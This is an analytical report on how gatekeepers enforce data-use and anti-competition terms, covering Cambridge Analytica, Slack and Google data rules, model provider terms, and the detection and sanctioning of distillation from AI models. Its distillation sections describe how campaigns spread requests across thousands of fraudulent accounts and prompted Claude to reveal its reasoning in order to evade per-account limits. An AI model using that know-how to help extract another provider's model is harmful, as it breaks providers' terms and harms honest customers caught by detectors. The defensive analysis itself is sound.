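4. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to supply Cambridge Analytica with personality scores. A survey firm then paid about 270,000 Facebook users to take a test in the app, which collected data about them and their friends.
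5. Kogan used the test results to predict the friends' personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. By the end of May 2015, Cambridge Analytica had scores, names, birthdays and locations for about 30 million Americans.

Facebook's API was designed to supply user data to developers, so they did not need to break in to get it. According to the Department of Justice, developers got access by ticking a box to accept the rules. Facebook's software checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check the policy's contents. The platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012.

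Asking users for consent did little to protect them either. At first, about half of survey takers refused to let the app collect their profiles. The FTC alleged that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added an assurance that the app would not download their names or anything else identifiable, although it did collect each user's Facebook ID.

Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, more than a year after the first data changed hands, when The Guardian asked about a story it was about to publish. In September, some of Facebook's advertising staff who were suspicious of Cambridge Analytica had asked for an investigation, but into a different possible breach, scraping, which means copying data from a site automatically without permission.

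### Why the deletion certificates proved nothing

Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica soon replied that it had. At that point the two had admitted only to sharing personality scores. In June 2016 Kogan signed a certificate stating that he had deleted everything, but also disclosing that he had handed over names, birthdays and other raw data. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a similar certificate in April 2017, stating that all the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted".

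The ICO later examined the company's computers and emails and found that its staff had searched the servers for the data by keyword in early 2016. But around the time Nix signed the certificate, they were still deleting more of it from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import", so the assurance Facebook had accepted more than a year earlier was wrong.

Even a truthful certification of deletion could not have covered every copy of the data. Kogan had shared parts of it with others, including the University of Toronto, and investigators found data that seemed to come from his company or Cambridge Analytica in personal Gmail accounts. Cambridge Analytica had also merged the data into a larger database of voter and consumer records and used it to predict people's political leanings. Deleting the original files would not have removed those predictions. In July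 2019 the FTC alleged that some people or organisations still had the data or models based on it.

The ICO's investigation also suggests how much work it takes to check a deletion. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, some of which it had seized under warrant. A platform that holds a signed deletion certificate has no power to seize evidence under warrant. Even with that power, the ICO could not always tell whether data had come from Kogan's app or establish which campaigns had used it. Several of the devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews.

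### What the FTC imposed

In July 2019, the FTC used a 2012 order against Facebook, from an earlier case about data shared with apps, to obtain a $5 billion penalty. This was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than twice the GDPR's 4% limit. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook gave up its right to appeal and had to pay within seven days of a judge's approval, which came on 23 April 2020. The largest GDPR fines, by contrast, remain mostly unpaid.

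The FTC collected money from the gatekeeper, Facebook, because there was little to take from the offender, Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC. Kogan and Nix settled, and the FTC required them to delete both the data and any "related work product that originated from the data". That wording matters for AI because it also covers what someone has made from the data.

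The order also told Facebook how to police its developers:

- Every developer must certify each year that it complies with Facebook's terms, and state its purpose for each type of data.
- Facebook must cut off any type of data for which a developer fails to do so. A developer that does not certify at all loses everything unless it puts this right within 30 days.
- Facebook must monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and through audits or other tests at least once a year.
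- Facebook must base its penalties only on how serious the violation was, the developer's conduct and history, and the law.

The last requirement responds to an allegation in the Department of Justice's complaint that Facebook considered how much money a developer brought in when deciding how severely and how quickly to punish it. The regulator tried to solve by order the problem that a gatekeeper gains too little from enforcing its terms.

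### What each control can verify

The order combines several controls, and other data platforms use similar ones. They differ in what they let the platform check:

| Control | What the platform can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Which data its API releases | What the developer does with that data |
| Rate limit | How much an app fetches, and how fast | Why the app fetches it |
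| Purpose declaration | Whether the data requested fits the stated purpose | Whether the stated purpose is true, and stays true |
| Security assessment | How well the developer protects the data when tested | Whether the developer misuses the data itself |
| Audit | The servers, logs and contracts that the developer shows | Copies and models that the developer hides |
| Deletion duty | That someone has signed a certificate | That no copy or model remains |

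Narrower access would have limited the damage at Facebook most. If Kogan's app had lost access to friends' data in April 2014, as new apps did, the survey would have yielded about 270,000 profiles instead of 30 million. However, exceptions and faults can undermine such a block. The Department of Justice alleged that dozens of favoured developers kept their access to friends' data after the general cut-off in April 2015, some until 2018. In a later proceeding, the FTC alleged that a 90-day limit on sharing had let data through since its launch and that Facebook had misrepresented it.

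Rate limits slow bulk copying. In May 2025 Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, imposed one on commercial apps that have not passed its review. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) allows these apps one request a minute, for at most 15 messages. Apps that a company builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute, for up to 1,000 messages each. Copying a million messages would take an unreviewed commercial app about 46 days and an internal app 20 minutes. Slack did not apply the new limit to apps that customers had already installed.

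Purpose declarations go out of date. Kogan at first used the app only for his own research, so an honest declaration in November 2013 would have been accurate until June 2014. If Facebook had asked again after a year, the survey would already have collected most of the data. Declarations still allow automated checks, in which a platform refuses data that the stated purpose does not require. Facebook's policy already limited apps to the data they needed, but the company routinely granted broad access without checking.

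Security assessments mainly protect against intruders and careless developers. Before Slack lists an app in its app store, the Slack Marketplace, it reviews the app's security and checks whether the permissions the app requests suit what it does. Slack says it does not certify or endorse the apps. Kogan's app could have passed such a review, because the danger came from the developer.

An audit can go further by examining a developer's contracts. At Kogan's company, this would have revealed the agreement with Cambridge Analytica, which paid the company £200,000 in January 2015. But no platform can audit every developer. Even 36,000 audits a year would have covered only one in a thousand of Facebook's apps. A platform would do better to audit the developers who fetch the most data, whom it can identify from its own records.

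AI training makes audits and deletion duties harder to enforce. A developer can train a model on a million messages, delete the messages and pass an audit of its storage. The finished model contains no readable list of the texts it was trained on. An auditor would need the training records, and a dishonest developer could have trained the model on another company's machines.

### Terms aimed at AI training

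Slack's terms show how platforms have adapted their rules to AI. Slack (2022) already barred developers from using its APIs to copy or compete with its service. It reserved the right to audit their apps and required them to supply proof that they complied. Those terms did not mention AI training.

The new terms took effect on 29 May 2025 for new apps and a month later for existing ones. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) says they prohibit exporting data in bulk, keeping permanent copies or indexes of it, and using it in large language models. The last prohibition can hardly cover every use of a model, because Slack also promotes a search API for "exciting new AI use cases". An app can use this API to find a few relevant messages when someone asks a question, without storing the whole conversation history. Slack presumably wants to let models summarise those messages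 but stop developers from training on them.

Slack can automatically enforce only the rate limit, because it can see when an app requests too many messages. If an app saved results from the search API, Slack would have to find out some other way.

Slack (2025) clarified in October 2025 that developers must maintain policies reasonably in line with its acceptable use rules, but are not responsible when their apps' users break them. Google Play is stricter and holds developers responsible for what third-party AI services do with data from their apps.

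Google's Limited Use rule allows developers who connect to services such as Gmail to use the data only for features that the user can see. For data from Google's office products, the rule also forbids training general-purpose AI models. A mail app could adapt a model to one person's writing style, but could not train a shared model on everybody's mail. Some apps that keep the most sensitive data on their own servers also need regular security assessments. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose recent agreement with technology companies covers similar conduct by AI agents, has inspection powers that Google and Slack lack.

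Public posts are harder to protect, because a developer can copy them from the website without using the API. In June 2025, X changed its developer agreement to forbid using its posts to train foundation models, the large models behind most AI products. That month Reddit, which licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for allegedly taking posts without a licence. In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and several scraping firms. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's answers reproduced the content within hours.

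A trap of this kind can reveal that someone has copied data, even when the platform cannot inspect the copier's servers. It works best when a product displays the data it copied, as a search engine does. A model trained on the same post might never repeat it, so the trap could miss the copying.

### What model providers promise and require

Model providers also receive user data, but from their customers, who often add information from their own records to what users type. The terms between provider and customer bind both sides.

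The provider's main promise is not to train on this material. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content includes the questions and the model's answers. It is also confidential, so Anthropic must destroy it on request, except for copies in automatic backups and copies the law requires it to keep.

An API customer cannot see a breach of data-use rules, because it knows what it sent to Anthropic but not what Anthropic's training data contains. If it suspected a breach, it would have to rely on a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator to find out.

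People who use the providers' own chatbots get a weaker promise. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services from November 2025. Five of the six providers stated explicitly that they train on what users type and on the answers unless the user opts out. Google was less explicit. The AI Accountability Lab's website for the study notes that Anthropic still used a conversation for training after an opt-out if the user had rated an answer in it. A question about a divorce could therefore become training data if someone typed it into the chatbot Claude, but not if they typed it into another company's app that uses Claude through the API.

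In return, Anthropic requires its customers to obey privacy law and guarantee that they have "all rights and permissions" needed for what they submit. Customers must warn their users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. They must also answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. They may not train competing models on the outputs.

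Anthropic can suspend a customer that breaks these rules, but it can see only part of what the customer does. Suppose a bank runs an assistant on a provider's model, and a user asks why a payment failed. The bank's software looks up the user's account, copies the relevant lines into a prompt with the question, and sends it to the provider. The provider does not see the rest of the bank's database, the privacy notice the user accepted, or what the bank later does with the conversation.

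The model provider also cannot tell where the data came from. If a developer indexed Slack messages in breach of Slack's terms and sent extracts to a model, the prompts could look the same as those from an app that had followed the rules. Slack would have seen the developer retrieve the messages, and the model provider would have received some of them, but neither could see the developer's index.

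A provider could ask for access to its customers' databases, but that would create a new privacy risk. Asking a customer for specific evidence, such as its consent screen or its contract with the platform that supplied the data, would be more reasonable. Anthropic's right to request information might cover this, though Anthropic would need a reason to ask.

### Applying the five conditions

| Condition | Data platform: ban on training with its users' data | Model provider: customers' duties towards their users |
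|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes before release, no afterwards | Partly: the provider can close the account, but the customer keeps the data |
| Sight | Poor: the platform sees what a developer fetches, not what it trains | Poor: the provider sees prompts, not databases or most consent screens |
| No good alternative channel | Mostly for private messages; much weaker for public posts | No: the customer can switch to another provider or run a freely available model |
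| Clear definition | Mostly for training; less so for storing, indexing or summarising | Partly: whether the customer has the necessary permissions depends on facts the provider does not know |
| Gain from enforcing | Mixed: strong against a rival, weak against a valuable partner | Weak: the provider would lose a paying customer |

Before a data platform such as Slack releases messages, it can enforce its terms by withholding them, much as Apple withholds the IDFA. After release, it has to detect misuse, as Apple does with fingerprinting, but it has less to examine. A tester can watch an iPhone app run on a phone, while a training run may leave no evidence outside the developer's own servers.

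If a tester secretly trained ten models on data from a platform's API, the platform might notice those that required an unusually large download but would probably miss the others. A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on deciding whether to release the data, and use certificates mainly to inform honest developers of their duties.

Model providers are the weaker gatekeepers because they never controlled the customer's data, and a customer who loses access to one model can usually find another. Their terms are more useful for settling who is responsible for a problem than for detecting one.

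### Whose interests the terms protect

Critics argue that platforms use these terms to protect their own business. Glean sells a search tool for a company's documents and messages, and its customers could previously include their Slack conversations in its index. In an email intended for these customers, Glean warned that the new terms would keep Slack data out of its index and make it harder for them to use their own information with their chosen AI product (Cyprus Mail, *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports*, 2025). The messages belong to the customers, and many of them wanted Glean to have access.

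Salesforce replied that the terms protect customer data. It told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that trust was its "number one value". Slack says more specifically that a bulk copy can expose sensitive conversations and undermine the controls on who may read them. For example, when an employee leaves a private channel, Slack stops showing them its messages, but an outside index may keep showing them until someone updates it.

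The rate limit fits this explanation well, because it applies only to commercial apps that Slack has not reviewed. The ban on permanent copies fits less well, because it also binds the reviewed apps. Slack could have required those apps to update their indexes whenever someone's access changed, which would have dealt with much of the risk and let Glean keep its product. The rate limit's exemption for companies' internal apps does not show whether the explanation is correct, because a company is entitled to read its own messages, but an app it builds for itself also does not threaten Salesforce's sales.

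Slack accepts part of the restriction itself. According to its *Privacy Principles*, it does not use customer data to develop generative models, but it does analyse messages to build other models, such as those that recommend emoji and channels. X is harder to defend because it had trained its chatbot, Grok, on users' public posts before it forbade developers to train on them.

A term written for commercial reasons can still protect the people whose data it covers. Slack has good reason to watch for rivals that download millions of messages, and its users benefit if it catches one. Problems arise when a platform's interests differ from its users'. Reddit cannot object to AI training as such, because it sells permission for it. It argues that a licence lets it impose conditions, including that buyers respect users' deletions. A licence is better than no contract, but Reddit would still have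 to find out whether a buyer had removed a deleted post from its training data.

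## Detecting the use of model outputs to train competing models

A model provider can see more than an app store or a data platform, because every question and answer passes through its servers. In February 2026 Anthropic used its records to accuse three Chinese AI companies of collecting millions of answers from its Claude models to train their own. The company identified them by how they used Claude, since it could not see the training itself. A customer who wanted only a few thousand answers would be much harder to notice.

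### What the clauses forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models to build competitors, but they draw the line in different places.

Anthropic forbids its business customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service", and gives training a competing AI model as one example. A company could therefore breach the clause without training a model, for instance by having Claude write the software for a rival coding assistant.

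In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't share those models with others, and they may customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Education terms* contain a shorter ban on developing models that "compete with OpenAI".

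Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers from using the service to build models that compete with it, or to extract or replicate the models behind it. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, Google's general terms go further and prohibit using Google's AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, but don't define precisely which content they cover. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five providers and had particular trouble working out which of Google's documents applied.

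Four hypothetical customers show where the clauses differ:

| What the customer does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Gemini API terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a general-purpose chatbot on the outputs and sells it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Has the model write software for a rival coding assistant, but trains nothing | Probably a breach | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Trains a private model to sort its own customers' complaints | Probably allowed | Expressly allowed | Probably allowed, though the general terms may forbid it |
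| Trains a model to summarise medical notes and sells it to hospitals | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last customer is the hardest to judge. Claude, GPT and Gemini can all summarise medical notes, and arguably almost any model that handles text competes with them. One reviewer might see a rival product, while another might see a specialised tool that none of the providers sells. It is also unclear whether a university competes with them when it publishes a distilled model for research. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would expressly permit genuine research, which could settle research cases like this if it covered distillation.

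Other clauses give customers ownership of the outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI assign their customers whatever rights they have in the outputs. xAI's terms emphasize ownership more than most, and they also let users of its Grok models keep what the models produce. A customer who owns an output is still bound by a promise about how to use it, but that promise does not apply to anyone else.

In a draft review in August 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, found no restriction in the public terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and the Gemini API that carries over to people who later receive ordinary outputs. If a customer publishes 10,000 answers, a company with no contract with the provider may be able to train on them without breaching anything. The customer could still be in breach, since Anthropic forbids customers to help anyone else try to build a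 competitor.

### Why there is no equivalent of the IDFA

Apple could withhold the IDFA, its advertising identifier, because apps work without it. A model provider cannot withhold its answers because they are what it sells. It also cannot make its answers useful only to honest customers, because a good explanation of a programming error helps the person who asked and also makes a good training example. Any training on those answers takes place on machines the provider cannot access.

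Providers can give distillers less to copy by showing less of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable for training because it demonstrates how to reach an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who tried to get Claude to write out or reconstruct its reasoning. Showing less reasoning also makes answers harder for honest customers to check.

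Anthropic is also developing safeguards meant to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It has not published results. Like withholding, this is difficult because most of the qualities customers pay for in an answer also make it useful for training.

A provider can also refuse to sell to certain customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Such a refusal works like a technical block only if the provider knows who its customers are.

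### What Anthropic found

Anthropic announced on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
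| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and tool use | Metadata and technical infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts and training favours those that score well, so a developer can use Claude's scores to improve a model that never imitates Claude's writing.

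The evidence against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary business might also switch to a better model, but rarely that quickly and on that scale.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. It saw the requests directly but inferred what the accused companies did with the answers, and it described its evidence without publishing the records. It also has reasons to stress the problem, since it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for American limits on chip exports.

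Other providers' reports make Anthropic's general account more credible, though they do not confirm its individual figures. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that February, and Google cited a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

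### Why limits on single accounts fail

Sixteen million exchanges divided among 24,000 accounts comes to about 670 each, or 22 a day if spread over a month. A programmer working with Claude could easily exceed that. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account in these campaigns.

A provider would have had to cap every account at about 335 exchanges to halve the total, assuming all accounts were equally active and nobody opened more. Many honest customers would hit such a limit within days.

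The average also hides large differences. Anthropic attributes hundreds of accounts to Moonshot. If that means fewer than 1,000, each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average, at least five times the overall average. A limit would have caught more of Moonshot's activity than the overall average suggests, but 3,400 exchanges is still modest for a business that has built an app on Claude.

A limit makes more sense for the group of accounts one customer controls. Counted as single customers, MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot over 3.4 million. Some large businesses may send as many requests, so such totals would not prove a breach, but they would justify asking who the customer is and what it is building. DeepSeek's total of roughly 150,000 would stand out much less. To count this way, a provider must first find out which accounts belong to the same customer.

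### What providers can look for

**Identity checks** connect an account to a real person or company. Anthropic has a contractual right to ask customers who they are, and it has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. These checks help it refuse customers it does not want to serve, but they cannot show what a genuine customer will do with the model's outputs. Kogan, for example, was a genuine Cambridge researcher when he created his Facebook app.

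**Traffic patterns** show what an account asks for, how often and in what form. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its full reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, to find these patterns.

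Legitimate customers can also send repetitive traffic in a narrow area, which can look like distillation. An insurer might send the same instructions with 50,000 different claim forms, and a researcher might compare models by asking each of them thousands of exam questions. A classifier that has seen few such customers could easily mistake them for distillers.

**Links between accounts** can show that one organisation is behind many of them. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Such links would also appear if a company paid for all its employees' accounts with one card, so the provider needs to examine the traffic or know the customer's identity to judge whether anything is wrong.

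**Sharing information between laboratories** helps because distillers rarely rely on one provider. American security agencies list 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that they believe Moonshot used. Each company would have seen only the requests to its own models. Anthropic now shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The White House also plans to share intelligence with American companies, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

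Sharing makes mistakes more serious, though. If one provider wrongly lists a start-up as a distiller and the others act on the list without checking, the start-up could lose access to all the leading models at once. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing their evidence and letting each company reach its own conclusion, but they would have to leave out customers' confidential questions and answers.

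Small-scale distillation may escape all of these methods. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

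Five thousand answers is about as many as eight average accounts collected in Anthropic's case. The researchers published their method in a paper, but a provider would find little evidence of a similar project that a company kept secret. Even after reading the paper, a reviewer would have to decide whether an academic project that improves another company's model counts as developing a competitor.

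### When half the flags are wrong

Distillers, customers who train competing models on a provider's outputs, are probably a small minority, which makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose 1% of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 distillers' accounts and 9,900 accounts that had broken no rule.

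The detector correctly flags 9,000 accounts. But 1% of the 990,000 honest accounts is 9,900, so more than half of the flagged accounts have done nothing wrong. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumptions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% break the term; the detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
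| The detector catches every violator | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| Only 0.1% of accounts break the term | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Catching every violator would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would make nine out of ten flags correct. A provider should therefore work on false alarms first. The last row shows the risk of testing a detector on a sample with equal numbers of violators and honest customers. The detector would appear to be right in 99% of its flags, and could then be wrong in more than 90% of them in use.

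If a second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 8,100 of the 9,000 correct flags and only 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Almost 99% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

The two checks' mistakes must be unrelated, however. If the first detector flags the insurer for its repetitive prompts, another test of repetitiveness will probably flag it too. A better second check would use different evidence, such as the customer's identity or an explanation of what it does with the answers. The insurer could show its claims system, which a distiller would find harder to imitate.

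The second check would also miss more violators, 1,900 of the original 10,000. If each made 670 exchanges, they would collect about 1.3 million answers, more than eight times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

How much certainty a provider needs depends on how it plans to act. A request for information takes some of an honest customer's time, whereas closing the account could put the customer out of business. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) recommend an intermediate measure, subtly altering the responses sent to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them.

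Altering answers has an advantage over closing an account, because it reduces the value of the data without relying on the distiller to obey. But in the first row of the table, 9,900 honest customers would also get altered answers and might never find out, whereas a customer who loses access knows to complain. If its answers became slightly less accurate, the insurer might make wrong decisions about claims and blame its own software. A provider that uses this method should reserve it for accounts that have failed more than one kind of check.

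### How much distillation explains

The agencies' advisory goes well beyond Anthropic's announcement. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

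The agencies base that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but some of the details should be treated with caution. They state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so those two models could have contributed only to later versions.

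The list of models that Moonshot used also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. According to the Apache Software Foundation's review, the model's licence does not restrict its outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can train on its answers without breaking a term, so its inclusion is not evidence of a breach. These problems do not undermine the whole advisory, but they are a reason not to treat every entry in it as a proven violation.

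Chinese officials reject the accusations. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, a report in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), quoted the commerce ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused the United States of a double standard. The foreign ministry called the claims smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

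The officials are right that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal in itself. The charge of a double standard also has some force. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their own training data. However, this defence does not address Anthropic's complaint that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke a contract to distil its models without permission.

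People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation explains part of the rapid progress.

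Counting exchanges cannot resolve the disagreement. Resolving it would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers and comparing the results, and only the Chinese companies have the models and data to do that for their own products. Distillation can pass on selected skills, but AsiaOne reports that it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

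In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar argument from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, that the abilities of distilled models may not last as providers get better at detecting distillation. But in June, four months after Anthropic described its improved defences, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which was still Anthropic's most advanced model on sale in September. If the accusation is correct, detection had not yet deterred one of the companies Anthropic had publicly named.

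### Applying the five conditions

| Condition | Answer for the ban on training competing models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Mostly no | The provider can refuse a customer or hide some reasoning, but it has to supply the answers it sells |
| Sight | Partly | It sees every request and reply, but not the training, and small projects resemble ordinary use |
| No good alternative channel | Partly | Other providers sell strong models and some models are free to download, but few match the best |
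| Clear definition | Partly | A general-purpose rival is a clear case; a specialised or academic model often is not |
| Gain from enforcing | Yes | The provider protects its own product from a competitor |

A model provider can see more evidence of a breach than a data platform can. Slack can see a developer fetch messages, but the developer could use them in a search tool or to train a model. A developer who trains a competing model on another model's outputs has to write the prompts that produce them, and the wording of those prompts can reveal which skill the developer wants to copy.

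If ten testers each secretly collected a million answers in a narrow area, the provider might well find more than half of the testers within three months. If each collected 5,000, it would probably find very few. The clause against training competing models treats both groups alike. A provider that wants to enforce it consistently would do better to define a breach partly by scale, or at least to tell customers which small projects it will permit.

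Even early detection has a limited effect, because the customer keeps the answers it has already received. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but could not take back the 13 million exchanges. An app store, by contrast, stops the income from a forbidden practice when it removes the app.

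## Choosing a sanction when a term is broken

When a gatekeeper finds a breach, its options range from a warning to closing the developer's account or suing. Apple has got large developers to change their apps by threatening to remove the apps or by suspending part of the developers' access for a day or two. Model providers can cut a customer off within days, but may struggle to win damages from one that has trained a competing model. Because detectors also flag innocent customers, a gatekeeper should prefer sanctions it can undo.

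### The range of sanctions

| Sanction | Speed | Cost to the developer | Harm to bystanders | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | Days or weeks, if the developer complies | Low | The breach continues in the meantime | Nothing to reverse |
| Rejected update | Immediate for the new version, but the old one stays available | Low at first, rising with delay | Users wait for new features and security fixes | Easy |
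| Reduced access, such as a lower rate limit | Immediate | Moderate | Some features slow down or stop | Easy |
| Suspension | Immediate | High while it lasts | Users lose the service | Mostly easy, though some customers may not return |
| Removal from an app store | Immediate for new downloads, but installed copies usually keep working | High | Existing users stop getting updates | Possible, but new sales are lost |
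| Account ban | Immediate | Highest, because it affects every product on the account | Users of the developer's other products suffer too | Hard after a long ban |
| Lawsuit | Often years | Legal fees and possibly damages | Usually little | A higher court can overturn the judgment |

Most of these sanctions only stop a developer from getting more data or outputs. A gatekeeper can demand that the developer delete what it already has before restoring access, but Facebook's experience with deletion certificates shows that a developer's promise to delete data may be unreliable. A court can order deletion and punish a developer that disobeys.

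The more harm a mistaken sanction would do, the surer the gatekeeper needs to be that the customer broke the term. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged customer really did break it, *B* the harm the sanction prevents if they did, and *H* the harm it does to an innocent customer. The sanction does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*).

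If closing a distiller's account prevents €20,000 of harm, but closing an honest customer's account costs that customer €60,000, the provider should be at least 75% sure that the customer is a distiller before closing the account. A two-day suspension while the customer explains itself might cost an honest customer only €2,000. If it prevented the same €20,000 of harm, the provider would need to be only about 9% sure. If 48% of a detector's flags are correct, as in the earlier example, a flag would justify the suspension but not the closure.

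A provider may set the bar lower than this, because most of the loss from closing an honest customer's account falls on others. If it counts only the €5,000 in fees it would lose, it will close an account when it is just 20% sure that the customer broke the term.

### Facebook's certificate and Uber's fingerprinting

In January 2019 Apple used a sanction that disabled apps already on people's phones. Its enterprise programme lets a company install apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Facebook and Google had used it to distribute market research apps to the public, as Meyer reports in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook* (2019). Facebook paid teenagers $20 a month in gift cards to use its app, Facebook Research, which gave the company full access to their phone and web activity, according to Engadget (2019).

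Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate, the credential that makes an iPhone trust a company's internal apps. This disabled Facebook Research and the apps Facebook's staff used for work, but the public Facebook app kept working. Employees were angry and said they could not do their jobs, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). The article called the revocation the first time Apple had directly punished Facebook. Apple restored the certificate by 31 January, a day after news of the revocation, and Google's access the same week.

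Facebook ended the programme on iPhones, but Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019) reports that it did so after the news site TechCrunch exposed the app, so bad publicity may have mattered as much as Apple's sanction. In June 2019 Facebook launched a new paid research app, Study, for adults with Android phones.

The employees suffered because the certificate covered far more than the offending app. A gatekeeper can avoid this by issuing a separate credential for each app, or a separate API key for each product, so that it can disable one without affecting the rest. Separate credentials would also have eased the strong pressure on Facebook to settle quickly, because its staff could have kept working.

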